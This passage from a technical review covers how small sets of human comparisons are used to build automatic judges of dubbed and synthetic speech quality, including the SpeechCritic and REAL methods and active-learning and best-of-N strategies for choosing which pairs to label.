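A few hundred human comparisons are too few to train a large judge from scratch, but they can help correct an existing one. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used 315 comparisons to find which acoustic measurements predict listeners' judgments. It gave the resulting predictions as hints to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then labelled more than 10,000 comparisons. BATON also extended human labels to new clips, but it trained a small reward model directly on the labels and used that model to score the clips.

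### Comparing two Japanese clips with an English original

Most of the researchers work at Netflix, and the task resembles choosing between two dubs of a line. The listener hears an English recording and two Japanese clips, A and B, with the same meaning, and picks the better clip overall. The listener then answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each of five qualities: similarity to the English speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation, and technical faults such as clicks or noise.

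Twenty native Japanese speakers who understand English took part. Three of them judged most comparisons, and all 20 judged a special set of 30. This gave 315 comparisons for developing the method and 290 for testing it.

Of the eight audio models that the researchers tried without training, Gemini was the most accurate at picking the better clip overall. But when judging the five qualities, it called a tie only 20% of the time, while people did so 55% of the time. This adds to the biases described in the previous section.

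### From measurements to hints

Huo and colleagues screened 14 automatic measurements. For each one, they calculated the gap between clips A and B. They split the development comparisons into five parts, fitted a simple model on four of them to predict the listeners' majority verdict from the gap, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which measures accuracy on each of the three answers separately and averages the results. A judge that relies on the most common answer therefore scores poorly. If 52% of the correct answers are ties, a judge that always answers "tie" is right 52% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 23%.

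| Quality | Measurement kept | Macro-F1 from answer frequencies alone | Macro-F1 with the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Speaker similarity | 20.9% | 29.1% |
| Emotion | Difference in how excited the voices sound | 19.2% | 36.0% |
| Timing | Differences in length and in the rise and fall of loudness | 18.6% | 54.7% |
| Pronunciation | Character error rate | 26.7% | 50.6% |
| Technical faults | None | – | – |

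Speaker similarity, a standard reward for TTS systems, was the weakest of the four. UTMOS did not help predict verdicts on technical faults, so Gemini got no hint for that quality. Some choices also relied on very small tests with expert listeners. For example, adding loudness to the timing measurement raised accuracy from 66.7% to 74.1% on 27 pairs, a difference of two pairs.

A logistic model then turned each retained measurement into three probabilities:

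$$\big(P(A),\,P(\text{tie}),\,P(B)\big)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\alpha+\beta\,\frac{\Delta-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the two clips, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of that gap in the development set. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each contain one number per answer, which the model learns from the human verdicts. The softmax function raises $e$ to each of the three resulting scores and divides each power by the sum of all three, so the probabilities add up to one.

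As an example with invented numbers, suppose clip A's timing is closer to the English than clip B's, with a gap of 0.30, and that $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.20$. The standardised gap is 1.5. If $\alpha=(0,\,0.5,\,0)$ and $\beta=(1,\,0,\,-1)$, the scores are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for a tie and −1.5 for B. The hint is then about 71% for A, 26% for a tie and under 4% for B.

If the measurement predicted human verdicts poorly, training would give it a smaller $\beta$. With $\beta=(0.2,\,0,\,-0.2)$, the same gap gives 36% for A, 44% for a tie and 20% for B. The hint therefore reflects how well the measurement predicts human verdicts, as well as which clip it favours.

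This is also why 315 comparisons can be enough. Only differences between the three scores matter, so each quality requires fitting just four independent numbers, or 16 for all four qualities. A neural network that learned to judge the sound directly would have to fit far more numbers.

Gemini received the hints along with the audio, both transcripts and the instructions. It could overrule the hints, and none of them indicated the overall winner. It labelled 11,824 comparisons and explained each verdict, and 9,797 of these passed checks on format and confidence.

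### What the hints improved

Huo and colleagues tested the hints on 272 comparisons between synthetic clips. The changes in this table come from unrounded figures:

| Measure | Gemini alone | With hints | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on the five qualities | 42.3% | 48.5% | +6.3 (3.0 to 9.4) |
| Average difference from people's tie rates, in points | 35.2 | 24.8 | −10.4 (−13.4 to −7.4) |
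| Correct overall verdicts | 71.3% | 69.9% | −1.5 (−7.0 to 4.0) |

The hints clearly improved Gemini's verdicts on individual qualities, but it still called too few ties. For voice, its tie rate rose only from 10% to 18%, compared with 52% for the listeners.

The overall verdict did not improve. The drop was about four comparisons and could easily be due to chance, but the interval also rules out a gain of much more than four points. DPO needs only a winner and a loser, so these results provide no evidence that the hints are worth adding when collecting labels for DPO.

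Better verdicts on the five qualities might still lead to better overall verdicts. When the researchers added up the listeners' votes on the five qualities with equal weight, the total predicted the listeners' overall choice in 93% of development comparisons. They don't report trying this with Gemini's verdicts. The 93% may be inflated, because the same listeners gave both kinds of verdict on the same page.

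### Training a smaller judge

The researchers used Gemini's labels to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the open model behind SpeechJudge's judges. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Supervised training** taught the model to reproduce Gemini's verdicts and explanations word by word.
- **Distillation** had the model write its own answer while a frozen teacher model calculated how probable each possible next token should be. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher also saw notes drawn from the machine labels, which the model did not.
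- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded a correct overall verdict. If that verdict was correct, the model could also earn credit for the individual qualities, but only for those on which one clip was better.

The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model. A comparison is "clear" if at least 80% of listeners agreed on the overall winner.

| Training | Overall, all 290 | Overall, 170 clear | Overall, 120 contested | Macro-F1 on the five qualities |
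|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| Supervised | 69.5% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 85.7% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Distillation from the supervised judge | 71.7% | 85.1% | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.8% | 87.3% | 54.7% | 44.6% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 85.9% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

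Supervised training made the biggest difference, mostly because the untrained model called an overall tie, which the task doesn't allow, in 78% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then improved the score on clear comparisons by 3.9 points but didn't improve it on contested ones. It lowered the score on the five qualities, probably because it gave no reward for correctly calling a tie.

The student distilled from Qwen3-Omni inherited its teacher's strengths and weaknesses, and was good at picking the overall winner but poor at judging the five qualities. When Qwen3-Omni wasn't given the extra notes, its student got only 56.8% of overall verdicts right. The gains after supervised training are uncertain because each overall figure, based on 290 comparisons, has a margin of error of about five points.

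The low scores on contested comparisons may reflect unreliable labels more than a poor judge. Most of these labels come from a 2–1 vote. If three people guess on a pair with no real difference, their majority vote still becomes the "correct" answer, and no judge can predict it more than half the time.

The votes also show what a good score would be. Among the 276 test comparisons with three listeners, all three agreed on 160, so two listeners from the same panel agreed (160 + 116/3) / 276 = 72% of the time. A fourth listener would match the majority between 72% and 78% of the time. The lower figure applies if some pairs are obvious and listeners guess on the rest, and the higher one if all pairs are equally difficult. The best trained judges, at about 74%, are roughly as good as one more listener. Huo and colleagues give a higher human figure of 85.8%, but they compare each listener with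 a majority that includes that listener's own vote.

Adding more machine labels eventually stopped helping. Supervised training on 20% of the labelled comparisons gave 69.0% overall accuracy, 80% gave 69.5%, and all of them gave 67.8%. This is consistent with Gemini repeatedly making the same mistakes.

The researchers didn't train a judge on Gemini's labels without hints. That test matters for cost because it would show whether the 315 human-labelled comparisons made the final judge any better. They also didn't use the judge to train a speech generator.

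Listeners found that reinforcement learning improved the explanations. In 11 of 28 judgements they thought the explanations cited better audible evidence after reinforcement learning, in one they preferred those from supervised training, and in the other 16 they saw no real difference. But good explanations don't guarantee correct verdicts. Listeners also liked the longer explanations of the judge that had learned from Qwen3-Omni, mainly in cases where some of its verdicts were wrong.

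### The same method in Spanish

Huo and colleagues repeated the procedure with Spanish clips, using 307 new comparisons for development and 307 for testing. They replaced character error rate, which was unsuitable for these clips, with a measure of how strongly a clip sounds like Spanish.

The Spanish judge chose the better Spanish clip in 66.0% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for Gemini without hints. The Japanese judge, which had not been trained on Spanish clips, scored 65.9% on the same test. The Spanish judge scored 70.9% on the Japanese test. A developer adding a language may therefore be able to reuse an existing judge and pay only for a test set, although two languages are a small sample.

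Results were less encouraging on an outside test, VOX-DUB, a public set of clips from commercial dubbing systems. The Spanish judge had a macro-F1 of 38.7%, below the 40.0% for Gemini without hints and above the 30.2% for random answers.

### Counting all the human work

The paper's headline figure of about 300 comparisons covers only the Japanese development set. Those 315 comparisons took 1,166 individual judgements, because all 20 listeners judged 13 of them. The test set took another 1,108. All 20 listeners also judged three comparisons that are in neither set, which brings the total to 2,334 judgements.

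Each judgement involved three clips and six questions. If each took 136 seconds, as a full audio trial did in the San Diego experiment, the Japanese work would take about 88 hours and cost about 1,060 dollars at 12 dollars an hour. Bilingual listeners may charge more. The Spanish sets needed at least 1,842 further judgements, and the expert tests and the study of explanations required additional work. Reinforcement learning used 651 labelled comparisons, but the researchers don't specify whether people or Gemini labelled them.

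Even with all of this, SpeechCritic needed far less human work than SpeechJudge, which had nearly 250,000 judgements. Almost half of the Japanese judgements were used for testing, and a developer can't replace those with machine labels because they are needed to check the machine.

### REAL: more detail from labels that already exist

*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to filter detailed reports written by other models. The reports covered Chinese pairs from SpeechJudge. Two audio language models independently described the differences within each pair, and a third model timestamped each spoken character. A text language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared the descriptions and sent back questions about specific moments where they disagreed. The process used up to 15 model calls per pair.

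Each resulting report linked moments in each clip to faults or strengths and then to a winner. The researchers kept a report only if its winner matched the human label, which left 11,947 pairs. They trained an open model, MiMo-Audio, to write such reports from the text and the two clips.

The researchers tested SpeechCritic on 400 pairs from SpeechJudge's benchmark and on 207 harder pairs from four recent TTS systems. Ten people judged each of the harder pairs, and the researchers dropped any pair on which fewer than seven agreed.

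| Judge | 400 benchmark pairs | 207 harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio before training | 68.4% | 54.0% |
| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| REAL | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |

REAL gained 16.0 and 11.4 points over the model it started from. But it led SpeechJudge by only about six pairs on the benchmark. On the harder pairs, it scored slightly lower than Qwen3.5-Omni, one of the two models that described the clips for its training reports.

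REAL bought no new labels for training, but it doesn't suit developers who have only a few hundred labels. The labels it kept would cost about $8,500 at SpeechJudge's 71 cents per pair, and the pairs it discarded needed labels too. The harder test required at least 2,070 new judgements.

It is also unclear how much the detailed reports contributed, because Song and colleagues didn't train MiMo-Audio on the same pairs labeled only with the winners. Removing the time markers from its input lowered its score by about 1.5 points on each test. The filter checks only the winner against the human labels, so a report can pass with a wrong description of a particular pause or word.

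### Which comparisons deserve a listener

SpeechCritic's researchers paired clips at random within each quality they wanted to vary. A developer with a budget for 300 comparisons could instead try to choose the most useful ones, an approach called active learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the main aim of active learning as reducing the uncertainty that more data can remove.

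One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several small reward models on the same labels. If they all predict that two clips are equally good, people will probably be split too, and another label adds little. If half strongly favour one clip and half the other, the average prediction is the same, but a label would show which models are wrong.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this idea on text. For each prompt, they chose two answers from the outputs of 30 language models, and another language model picked the winner in place of people. One rule chose the pair with the greatest uncertainty. Their own rule, DeltaUCB, chose the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. The gains below are on benchmark scores from 0 to 1:

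| How they chose pairs | Gain after DPO | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random. Choosing pairs with large differences worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences give a less noisy training signal. The advantage may be smaller for speech, because several clips from one TTS model differ much less than answers from 30 language models.

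Earlier work also favoured large predicted differences, but for another reason. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first picked prompts for which the model was unsure what to write. From the resulting pairs, they had GPT-4 label those on which DPO's implied rewards differed most, because a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong causes a large correction. This raised win rates by 1 to 6% on average.

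Results since then are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over earlier selection methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a method like Muldrew's with random selection on the same budget and finds random selection hard to beat. This may be because a strong model's own outputs already make good training pairs, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

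None of this settles which labels should come from people when a machine can supply the rest. Using the SpeechJudge section's formula for the value of a label, replacing a machine label of accuracy $q$ with a human one of accuracy $p$ adds

$$(2p-1)^2-(2q-1)^2$$

With invented accuracies, the gain looks like this:

| Pair | Human accuracy | Machine accuracy | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious difference | 98% | 95% | 0.11 |
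| Moderate difference | 85% | 70% | 0.33 |
| Almost identical | 60% | 52% | 0.04 |

Human labels help most on pairs where listeners can hear a difference that the machine often fails to detect. Pairs with an obvious difference are good training examples, but the machine can label them. Very close pairs need several listeners (an assumption behind the triage rule in the section on listeners) and may still not be worth the money.

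### Picking the best of several clips

Another way to get informative pairs is to generate $N$ clips and pair the best with the worst, or with a random one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, where the rejected clip is a separate random sample and there are many possible clips, their result becomes

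$$r(y)=(N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the generator's clips that are no better than $y$. With $N=2$, the reward model learns that a clip better than 90% of the others beats an average one with a probability of 64%. With $N=8$, this rises to 98%. The ranking of the clips stays the same, but the larger $N$ makes each difference easier to learn.

The drawback is that the comparisons include fewer kinds of clip. Half of the winners come from the middle half of the quality range when $N=2$, but only 10% do when $N=8$, so the reward model is then trained on few examples of mediocre clips beating poor ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs is the bottleneck.

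Their analysis counts finding the best output as a single step, but a listener has to hear every clip. Choosing the best of eight clips takes as much listening as comparing four pairs. To reduce listening time, an automatic judge could propose the best and worst clips and a person could just confirm the winner, although the judge's biases would then affect which clips people hear.

### Choosing comparisons in listening tests

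No published study appears to have tested these selection methods on preference pairs for training a speech or audio generator, though researchers have used related methods to rank finished systems. Yasuda and Toda (2024), in *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning*, ranked synthetic speech with a sorting algorithm that selects which systems to compare next during the test. If system A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, listeners don't need to compare A with C. This reduced the number of system pairs from 351 to 83, and each pair received between 30 and 663 judgements, depending on need. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a competition that used this kind of sorting method.

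The best way to choose which sounds to compare may depend on how much listeners disagree. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) simulated listening tests with 8 to 32 sounds and random mistakes in 10% to 40% of judgements. Methods that estimate how much information each comparison would add generally gave the most reliable scores. When judgements were very noisy, however, comparing sounds with similar scores could work better, perhaps because the noise also distorted those estimates. Speech developers who rely on one listener per pair could face the same problem.
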